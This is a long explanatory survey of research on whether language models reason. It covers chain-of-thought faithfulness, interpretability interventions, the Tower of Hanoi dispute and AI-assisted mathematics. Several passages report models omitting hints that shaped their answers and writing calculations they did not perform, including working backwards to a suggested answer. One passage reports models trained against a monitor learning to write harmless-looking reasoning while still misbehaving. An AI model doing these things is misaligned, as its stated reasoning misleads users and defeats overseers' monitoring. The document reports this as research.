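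Models trained to reason at length mention more of what influenced their answers, but they still leave a lot out. In 2025 Yanda Chen and others added a hint to the prompt, such as "the answer is C". Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, although they would often have answered differently without it. In a study by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which lacks this training, only 7%. The gap between DeepSeek-R1's two scores suggests that such figures depend heavily on how the test is set up, so neither is a general measure of the model's honesty.

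Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines similar cases by looking inside the network. When Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal activity that represented the square root of 64, so the steps it wrote matched what it was doing. When it needed the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, it wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign that it had. In one test, they also suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, so that multiplying by 5 in a later step would give 4. Someone who read only the written steps would have seen a calculation in all three cases.

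Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omitting a hint doesn't necessarily make a trace unfaithful, because every explanation leaves something out and an incomplete trace can still contain only what reflects the model's workings. In their tests of three small open models, at least 80% of the answers that switched to the hinted option had traces that didn't mention the hint. They then generated 128 traces per question to estimate how often at least one of 16 traces would mention it. For Gemma 3 4B, with a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the estimate was close to 90%. They infer that much of what looks like unfaithfulness is only incompleteness.

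The 90% figure is possible even if a model rarely mentions the hint. If a model mentioned it in just 13% of its traces, independently each time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A user normally reads only one trace, which would omit the hint 87% of the time. For hints placed in the prompt's metadata or marked with black squares, generating more traces made almost no difference. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models treat a professor's opinion, unlike a black square, as something worth acknowledging. If so, what a model leaves out depends on what people usually mention as well as on how much space it has to write.

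Their other evidence is stronger. They replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the model still gave the hinted answer. In many settings it changed its answer more than 20% of the time, and in one setting 60%, so traces that omitted the hint had still helped to produce the answer. A further analysis indicated that a hint influences the answer partly by altering the steps in the trace. This is evidence that such traces are not mere decoration, but it does not support the claim that the model reasoned its way from the question to the answer, since the hint partly shaped the steps.

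Barez and colleagues consider written reasoning useful for communication and for spotting misbehaviour, but they object to relying on it without further checks. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about models that write out their steps, and in 217 of them the methods or safety arguments depended on the steps being faithful. They also warn that training can make written steps less faithful. When Baker and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that a monitor rated harmless, the models learned to write harmless-looking steps while still doing what the monitor was meant to catch.

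### When the steps do the work

Another way to test a trace is to put an error in it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that Gemma 2 9B had solved in at least three steps. The problems were school word problems from GSM8K, questions from MMLU, and harder reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They altered one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. If the steps determine the answer, the error should usually lead to a wrong answer.

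| Problems | Normal accuracy | Wrong answers after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The planted error had more effect on the problem sets that were harder for the model. But Jia and Mu had altered numbers in GSM8K and inserted false statements in the other two sets, so the kind of error could also explain the difference. They therefore tried false statements in GSM8K, which led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, and altered numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic, which did so 64.5% of the time. They attribute nearly all of the variation to difficulty. But the kind of error must also matter somewhat, because false statements in BIG-Bench Hard's calculation tasks, including the same arithmetic, led to wrong answers only 19% to 24% of the time.

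A model that still gets the right answer may have ignored the altered step, or it may have read the step and noticed the mistake. Jia and Mu used another language model to tell these apart, but the share of these cases it classed as ignoring the step was 4% with one wording of its instructions and 89% with another. So the experiment shows fairly reliably when an error spreads, but it reveals much less about what happens when one doesn't.

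The pattern fits the argument about layers. A model that can get from the triangle's sides to 30 in one pass does not need the steps it writes, so a mistake in them may not affect its answer. But to play the number game from 27, a model has to keep track of the current number in writing, and one wrong number will change the rest of the game. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other studies that similarly conclude that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to succeed.

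Even when a reasoning trace affects the answer, its later steps may not. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured how probable the final answer was after each step. Models typically went from changeable guesses to a stable answer, often in a single step and well before the end of the trace, and the remaining steps left the answer's probability unchanged. Cutting the reasoning off at that point shortened it by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. The later steps are therefore poor evidence of how the model found its answer, though they can still be useful as checks, just as it can be useful for a person to check a sum that turns out to be right.

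Tests that alter or delete steps can also mislead. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". They take this to mean that the step had little effect, but they also point out that networks often have several routes to the same result, and that when researchers block one, another can take over. The deleted step may therefore have contributed to the original answer even though the model could reach the same answer without it. Altering a trace also produces text that the model would probably not have written, so a wrong answer may come from the strangeness of the text rather than the content of the step.

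### Training on steps about the wrong maze

Kambhampati, who sees no extra magic in reasoning models, worked with Valmeekam, Palod and others to test whether the meaning of the steps matters at all. For *Beyond Semantics* (2025), they trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. A program can check every step of a maze solution, which is nearly impossible with pages of ordinary English.

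The correct steps came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always continues from the one with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the number of moves from the start to that cell and h is the number of moves from there to the goal, ignoring walls. For example, a cell three moves from the start, with the goal four columns to the right and two rows up, has f = 3 + 6 = 9. The trace records each cell the algorithm adds to the list and each one it finishes exploring.

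Valmeekam and colleagues trained some networks on mazes with their correct search traces and others on the same mazes with the traces shuffled, so that each maze came with a different maze's trace. The solutions were correct in both training sets. The table shows how often each network found a path through new mazes of the kind it had trained on.

| Steps in the training data | Loop-free mazes | Mazes with randomly placed walls |
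|---|---|---|
| None, solutions only | 10.0% | – |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The networks trained on irrelevant steps never wrote a valid trace, yet they did at least as well as the others. Further training that rewarded correct paths widened the gap between correct answers and valid traces. For the network trained on correct traces of mazes with random walls, accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that when intermediate steps help, it is not because of what they mean to a human reader.

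Part of the explanation may be that extra tokens let a network do more computation, whatever the tokens are. Barez and colleagues mention experiments in which models solved more problems after producing a row of dots. Because a dot can't record a result, dots allow more parallel calculations but not a longer sequence of them. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the tokens a model writes from the text a reader takes them to be, and proposes another possible explanation, that the tokens carry the state of a computation from one pass to the next. In the number game, "82" does this in a form anyone can read. A model might also use tokens in ways unrelated to their English meaning, though we can't tell from accuracy on mazes whether it does.

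The maze experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues shows that irrelevant steps can help, but not that meaningful steps have no effect on the answer in other models. Its networks had about 380 million weights and had never seen ordinary language, although they report largely similar results after training Qwen3 8B, an existing language model, on the same tasks. The maze results are compatible with Jia and Mu's finding that, in some models and on some problems, the content of a step changes the answer.

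Valmeekam and colleagues also understate how closely steps and answers were linked in one of their networks. This network was trained on correct traces of loop-free mazes, and when it solved a new maze of that kind, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time, even though a single illegal operation among perhaps thousands of tokens made a trace invalid. That rate is hard to explain unless the network had learned to imitate A* closely on such mazes, though Valmeekam and colleagues stress that it should be 100% if answers depended on valid steps.

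The network had not learned a version of A* that works on every maze. In a separate experiment, a network trained on loop-free mazes whose correct traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long solved 68% of new mazes in that range but only 16% of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Among its correct solutions, the share with valid traces fell from 88% to 52%. The network trained on many more loop-free mazes solved none of the cave-like mazes, whose passages form loops, although A* handles loops without any change. So a network can solve most problems of a familiar kind, and write out the right algorithm as it does so, without having a procedure that works on as wide a range of problems as the algorithm does.

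The length of a trace can be just as misleading. On loop-free mazes, the network wrote longer traces when A* needed more operations, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean exactly the same order). On mazes with random walls, the correlation was 0.02. The network solved none of those, so their trace lengths are weak evidence about successful work, but they show that a long trace doesn't prove that a problem is hard. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating a trace's tokens as thoughts, notes that some commercial products show users only a summary of the trace.

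### Probes and interventions

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text, instead of relying on its written reasoning. One method is to train a probe, a small separate program, to predict some fact from the activations. For Othello-GPT, which was trained only on lists of moves, the fact might be whether a particular square holds a black piece. If the probe predicts correctly for games it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the board.

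A network's activations may contain information that the network never uses. Millière and the philosopher Cameron Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right instruments might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Millière and Buckner list three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity represents something: the pattern must carry information about the thing, it must affect the model's behaviour in a way that suits the task, and the model must be able to get the thing wrong. A successful probe establishes only the first condition.

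The second condition calls for an intervention. The crudest kind is to switch off part of the network and see what it can no longer do. But networks spread information over many units, and each unit takes part in many jobs, so the damage is hard to interpret. A more precise method, activation patching, has three stages:

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is", which should give "Berlin".
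3. Run the German sentence again, but replace the activations of one component with those saved from the French sentence.

If the model now answers "Paris", that component carried information about the country, and the model used it to choose the answer. The experiment that altered Othello-GPT's record of a square was a similar intervention, and it gave much better evidence of an internal board than a probe alone could.

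Anthropic changed Claude's internal activity to rule out simple recall. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude answers "Austin", which it could have memorised from the same question online. The researchers found an intermediate step in which Claude's internal activity represented Texas. When they replaced this activity with the activity for California, the answer became "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised the answer would have had no such step to replace.

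Jia and Mu's experiment shows that a probe can predict a model's behaviour from information that mostly does not control it. Their probes predicted fairly well from Gemma's activations whether it would follow a planted error. But pushing the activations in the direction the probe had identified did not change the type of behaviour in over 11,000 generated continuations. Pushing in eight directions at once changed about a quarter of the cases in which the model had followed the error.

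In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) measure a model's competence by intervening on its internal representations. They first specify which properties should determine the answer to a task. To complete "Orangutans are ___", for example, a model should rely on the category orangutans belong to, not on whether the subject is singular or plural. They then alter the model's representation of each property and compare its answer with the one the specification predicts. The competence score is the average agreement between the two, from 0 to 1.

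This method resembles Harding and Sharadin's test for trying, except that the researchers make their changes inside the network. An intervention meant for one property may also damage others. Researchers also have to decide in advance which internal structure is the right one, which is a problem if a task can be done correctly in more than one way.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Children learn to add 36 and 59 by adding the units, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this sum without writing any steps, and found at least two parallel routes. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum must end in 5. Combining the estimate with the final digit gives 95.

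A rough estimate of a sum and its exact last digit can together give the exact answer. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer is 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so this method always gives the right answer if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. This suggests that an estimate that is too far off would produce an answer with the correct last digit that is wrong by ten. A tester could look for such errors without seeing inside the model.

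The part that handles the last digit is also active when the model adds without a written plus sign. The researchers found the activity for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" in a list of academic references, where the model was predicting the year of volume 36 of a journal. Volume 0 would have appeared in 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995. When they substituted the activity for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the model was adding. A table of memorised sums would not explain why the same component is active in both written sums and reference lists.

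*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes arithmetic in language models as even more of a patchwork, "a bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. For example, one unit in the network raises the probability of answers such as 5 and 005, and the paper links it to two rules, one for results between 4 and 6 and one for results that match the pattern 005. No such rule can do addition on its own, but a collection of rules that each favour some answers can single out the correct one, much as the size and the last digit do in Claude.

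When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. The false description is evidence that Claude can't explain how it adds, but not that it can't add, because it didn't use the method it described to get 95.

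A person or model can add without using the schoolbook method, as long as their success is no coincidence. Someone who works out 36 + 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1, for example, can add. But it matters which sums the method can handle. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method uses an estimate to within 5, which is easy to make for two-digit sums. For forty-digit sums, an estimate that close would take almost the whole calculation, so the model would need a different method, such as working column by column. The trace of 36 + 59 therefore supports the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku can add two-digit numbers by a real method, but it gives no reason to expect success with forty digits.

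Barez and colleagues argue that models should be held to a higher standard than people, even though people also misdescribe their own thinking. In important matters, people can be cross-examined against documents and other evidence. Developers can train a model, even by accident, to hide what drives its answers. Researchers may also inspect a model's activations, which they may not do with a person's thoughts. These are reasons not to trust a model's explanation of a medical diagnosis, even if the diagnosis is right.

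Internal workings matter more for "can reason" than for "can add", because reasoning is a process. If the hint in the cosine problem had been correct, Claude would have given the right answer, possibly with steps that looked fine, without reasoning its way to it. In the Dallas case, the intervention shows that Claude combined two facts, so it is fair to say that it reasoned, at least about this question. So far, researchers can establish this only for small examples. Anthropic's method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and understanding what it captured took hours of human work for a prompt of a few dozen words. Nobody can follow a long mathematical proof through a large network in this way. A proof checker can still confirm that every step is valid, whether or not the model used those steps to find the proof.

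## When does a failure count against an ability?

The horse Clever Hans gave right answers to sums without being able to add. The reverse can also happen, as when a student who can add freezes in an exam and gives wrong answers. So when a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or something about the test may have kept it from showing the ability. Changing the test can often reveal which.

### Babies, chimpanzees and image recognition

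Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands, as Firestone (2020) points out in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Psychologists therefore had babies watch puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised, so they apparently did know that unsupported things fall.

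A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, but the cause could be their vocal tract. To avoid this problem, researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but none of the grammar. This failure is better evidence of a missing ability than the failure to speak, because the vocal tract, the most obvious alternative explanation, can't explain it.

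Firestone wants researchers to treat machines in the same way. Some image-recognition networks of the 2010s labelled a meaningless pattern of grey bars "crossword puzzle", which is less bizarre given that they had to pick from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. Other failures persisted in fair tests. Networks of the same type could not learn to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still close to guessing after a million. Firestone thinks this difference was real, because networks and people had the same two answers to choose from and even ducklings can manage similar tasks.

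### The charge of bias

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that people judge language models by an uneven standard. When a model succeeds, critics point out that performance is not competence and look for memorised answers or shortcuts, but when it fails, they infer that it lacks the competence. Psychologists who study humans are cautious about inferring either competence from success or its absence from failure. Millière and Rathkopf call the uneven standard a bias, though they suspect it comes from a reasonable wish not to treat models as people.

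One of their examples concerns sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. A study found that people handled these better than language models did, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the sentences. When another researcher put a few solved examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people.

The charge fits anyone who treats a low score as a direct measurement of what a model lacks, but not everyone who reports a failure. Wu and colleagues, for instance, added easier questions to their base-nine sums and chess openings to check that the models had understood the changed rules.

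Millière and Rathkopf list three reasons a model can fail a test despite having the ability being tested. The test may also require a second, unrelated skill. The model may be limited to too little computation, as when it has to answer without writing out steps. Or another process inside the network may interfere with the one that would have produced the right answer.

### Two ways of asking the same question

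In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) studied unrelated demands in 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. In one experiment, they used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability, then showed it both sentences and asked it to reply with the number of the more grammatical one.

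The models generally did better when Hu and Frank compared probabilities. On the explicit question, the Pythia and OLMo models scored little better than chance, so a researcher who had asked only that question would have concluded that they could not tell the sentences apart. To answer the question, a model has to understand the instruction and connect each sentence with a number, and neither skill is part of grammar.

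Small models generally lost more from the harder method of asking than large ones did, and this difference was statistically significant in three of the four areas tested. When Hu and Frank examined one model at ten points during its training, its abilities showed up earlier with the easier method. A harder method can therefore exaggerate the gap in ability between large and small models, or make an ability seem to appear suddenly when it has been growing for some time.

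But an easier test is not always fairer. Another experiment used problems like this one: a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so how much does the coat cost? The correct answer is $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. In the easier version of the test, a model passed if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Small models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but they gave other answers a much higher probability than either, so they could pass the easier version without being able to solve the problem.

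### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known dispute about a failure began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple, some of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic, published a study of models that reason before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disc may move at a time, and a larger disc may never lie on a smaller one.
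- In Checkers Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row have to change ends by sliding or jumping into a single gap.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

To move ten discs in the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the nine on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

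The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc puzzle nearly every time, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18% of its attempts with eight discs and failed with nine. Most of the models failed River Crossing with only three pairs of people, which takes 11 crossings. As the puzzles got harder, the models wrote longer reasoning at first, but they wrote less as they neared the collapse, although most had plenty of their token allowance left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models fail to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

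### Impossible puzzles and long answers

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply mostly written by the model Claude Opus, showed that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat that holds three, at most five pairs can cross, but the test included puzzles with six or more. The checking program gave a model zero on these even if it had correctly identified them as impossible. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted their analysis to five pairs or fewer. They reply that most models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable, so their main finding stands.

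Lawsen also objected that long solutions might not fit within the 64,000-token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disc solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens and a 13-disc solution roughly 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs. But the limit cannot explain the failures at eight discs, where the whole solution takes only about 2,550 tokens and the first wrong move came at around move 40 or 50 out of 255.

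A model may still stop because it expects the answer to be too long. Lawsen cites one that wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." *Lost in Context* (2026) calls this "context anxiety" and measured how often it explained failures on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 discs, whose answers all fit within the models' limits. It accounted for 73% of the failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% of those of DeepSeek-R1, the two models that Shojaee and colleagues studied most closely. It accounted for 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Giving up therefore explains many failures of some models but few of others, and it doesn't explain an illegal move in the middle of a list.

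### The arithmetic of a flawless run

A single wrong move makes the whole solution wrong. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all m moves right with probability pᵐ. Ten discs require 1,023 moves, so at 99.9% accuracy per move the probability is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. The table gives the probability of a solution with no errors at three levels of accuracy.

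| Discs | Moves | 98% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 53% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 0.6% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Almost 0% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0% | 1.7% | 66% |

The score can therefore drop sharply without a sharp change in the model. A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves fails most ten-disc puzzles, though it evidently has a method. This calculation assumes that the model never notices and corrects a slip, as a careful person or a model that checks its work might. Lawsen does a similar calculation for tokens, but he rejects others' conclusion from it that such errors fundamentally limit language models. He thinks this conclusion wrongly assumes that models cannot recognise their limitations and adapt to them.

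However, a constant risk of slips does not fit all the results. A first mistake at around move 50 with eight discs suggests an accuracy of about 98% per move. At that rate Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have solved the five-disc puzzle only about half the time, but it nearly always did. It also tended to go wrong before move 50 with 12 discs but after move 100 with ten. The risk per move must therefore have depended on the size of the puzzle, perhaps because more discs are harder to keep track of.

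Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out slips by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token. It did no better, and with eight discs it did worse. This shows that random choice of tokens was not the main cause of its failures, but a model can still slip at temperature zero because its most probable token may be wrong.

### Knowing the method and carrying it out

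Lawsen asked several models to write a program to print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. They did so with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. He concluded that the models understood the solution and that the original test had measured their ability to write out a long list of moves.

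Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so a model can produce one without working anything out. They compare Lawsen's test to letting a student use software in an exam meant to test their understanding of integration. The possibility of memorisation is a good reason not to treat the program as evidence of planning. But it also weakens their own test, since a model that has memorised the method for the Tower of Hanoi does not have to plan the moves either.

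In their most informative experiment, the prompt included the method, and the models' performance still collapsed at about the same point. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the method rather than finding it. The Checkers Jumping version is less informative because the procedure in that prompt tries every possible move and backs up when it gets stuck, so a model that follows it still has to search for the solution.

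On this reading, the two sides disagree more about what "reason" means than about the models. Both accept that the models could state the method and that they often failed to write out hundreds of correct moves. Shojaee and colleagues count carrying out a long procedure without error as part of reasoning, while Lawsen treats it as clerical work.

### Later models and other conditions

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the problem of length, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, with each request starting from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often repeating legal moves in an endless loop. The results suggest that length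 does not fully explain the failures, but the stepwise version adds a new difficulty, because at each restart the model has to work out how far through the method it is.

River Crossing went very differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved the three-pair puzzle, which most of the earlier models had failed. It also reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four people. That takes 197 crossings, but one pair can ferry the others over, one pair at a time. Gemini had the most trouble with four and five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is, as Lawsen had argued.

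Newer models have not ended the dispute. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine families of puzzles. It attributes collapse in the Tower of Hanoi to small errors that compound once the solution is too long for a model to keep track of the discs. An agent that can run code avoids this difficulty because it can write and run a short program that generates the moves. As with the calculator, the agent's success supports a claim about the whole system, not the network alone.

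Comparing models with people would also help here. Few people could write down 1,023 moves without a board and make no mistakes, but nobody would conclude that those who failed cannot reason. Critics of AI often overlook such comparisons. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging machines against an inflated picture of human ability.

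### What an excuse needs

Someone determined to defend a model can always blame a failure on something else, such as an unclear prompt or an answer that was too long. Someone who does this every time can't learn anything from tests, and neither can the critics Michael worried about, who explain away every success.

Millière and Rathkopf hold that a demand excuses a failure only if it actually lowers performance (it is "genuine") and is conceptually separate from the ability in question (it is "auxiliary"). The explicit question about Rachelle's chairs meets both conditions. The output limit fails the first at eight discs, because the answer fits easily within it.

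Evidence that a demand lowered performance has to come from something other than the failure it is supposed to explain. The most direct evidence is a test that removes the demand but keeps the rest of the task. If the demand caused the failure, the model should now succeed, as the babies did at the puppet show. The new test must not supply the answer or let the model pass without the ability, as the easy version of the coat problem did. *LEAD* (2026) has a suitable design for puzzles. It gives every model the optimal strategy and varies how much the model has to do at once, from a long run of moves to a single move from a given position.

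A researcher can also add the suspected demand to a task that the model otherwise does well. For example, if long answers are the problem, the model should also stop early or make mistakes when it has to write out a list of 1,023 simple items with no puzzle to solve. If it writes that list without error, length alone does not explain the failure.

A dispute about analogies shows how to test an excuse for failure. If ABC changes to ABE, then MNO should change to MNQ, since the last letter moves two places forward. Models did well on such problems, but Lewis and Mitchell found that they did worse when the alphabet was scrambled. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models did badly without tools. If they are right, a model that gets help with counting should solve the scrambled problems too. If it still fails, that counts against its grasp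 of analogy.

The third kind of evidence comes from inside the network. Researchers who trained small networks on clock arithmetic found that a network could develop a general method while memorised answers still interfered with it. Its score on new sums improved once training had removed the memorised answers. One might object that an ability so easily disrupted is of little use. Millière and Rathkopf reply that the general method exists and that researchers can isolate it. That is a good answer if the claim is about what the network has learned, but someone who needs correct sums now can reasonably say that the network can't yet produce them.

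Whether a demand is auxiliary also depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model can work out how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, writing a thousand moves without a slip is an extra demand, and failing at it proves little. If the claim is that a model can carry out a long procedure exactly, that accuracy is the ability itself, so failure counts against the claim. The models of early 2025 had enough space to write out the eight-disc solution, and giving them the method did not help. Their illegal moves are therefore good evidence that they could not reliably carry out even a simple, familiar procedure for a few hundred steps without tools.

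## What do new theorems and working software establish?

By the summer of 2026, about a year after the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi, language models were solving famous open problems in mathematics. A new theorem is unusually good evidence of ability, because a model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody had. But the announcement of a theorem usually doesn't show how often the model fails, as a benchmark score does.

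### From final answers to full proofs

Many mathematics tests grade only the final answer. Every answer in AIME, an American school contest, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can grade it instantly, but a correct number does not show that the steps behind it were valid. *Proof or Bluff* (Petrov, Dekoninck, Baltadzhiev and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested 11 of the best reasoning models of the time on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires complete written proofs. Models that had done impressively on contests like AIME got poor grades, and the paper concluded that they had substantial limitations in writing rigorous proofs.

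That conclusion was soon out of date. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of its Gemini model had officially reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites this announcement and a paper arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have won gold. The poor grades covered 11 models in the spring of 2025 and did not predict how other models would perform by the summer.

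Nobody knows in advance whether an open research problem can be solved, whereas the setters of an olympiad problem know that a gifted teenager can solve it in a few hours. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One concerns a party where every two guests are related in exactly one of k ways. How many guests must there be before some three of them are all related to one another in the same way? With two kinds of relation, such as friends and strangers, the answer is six. The new result is that the number grows faster than exponentially as k increases. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that he had not necessarily expected to see this problem solved in his lifetime.

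### A map that sends three points to one

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that take a point (x, y, z) to another point and compute each new coordinate with a polynomial. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around a point. If the determinant is not zero there, the map sends nearby points to different places. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere never sends two points to the same place, however far apart they are, and a polynomial map can undo it. In one dimension this is easy to prove, because a polynomial with a constant, non-zero slope is a straight line.

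In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found using Claude Fable 5. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out the map, which has these three new coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). The first is (0, 0, −1/4), where every term containing x or y is zero. The second is (1, −3/2, 13/2), where xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first new coordinate is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The same sums with a few signs changed work for the third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2). Checking the determinant takes longer but needs only routine algebra. Ramos, Hulak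 and de Queiroz (2026) independently confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

Tao explains why nobody was likely to find this map by trying polynomials at random. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have degree as high as 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all but one must be zero. (Tao's post gives 1,299 such conditions instead of 1,329, apparently a slip.) Three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust, far fewer than the number of conditions they must meet.

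Recall cannot explain the result either. A day or two after the announcement, Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed about the conjecture before the counterexample. Claude objected that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open (Cook 2026, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*).

An explanation of the map followed within days. It starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic to get a cubic. A cubic such as (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) can be split this way in three ways, depending on which factor is taken as the linear one, so three different pairs have the same product. But if the linear polynomial and the quadratic have no root in common, a small change to them moves the roots only slightly, and one can still tell which root belongs to the linear one. Two different pairs that are close together therefore never have the same product.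 The last step restricts the pairs to a three-dimensional set that is ordinary space in different coordinates. Tao can verify this step but has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

### A proof too long to read

Most new theorems do not come with an example that anyone can check by multiplying fractions, so mathematicians increasingly rely on proof checkers such as Lean for long arguments. A Lean proof is a kind of computer program, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or results already proved.

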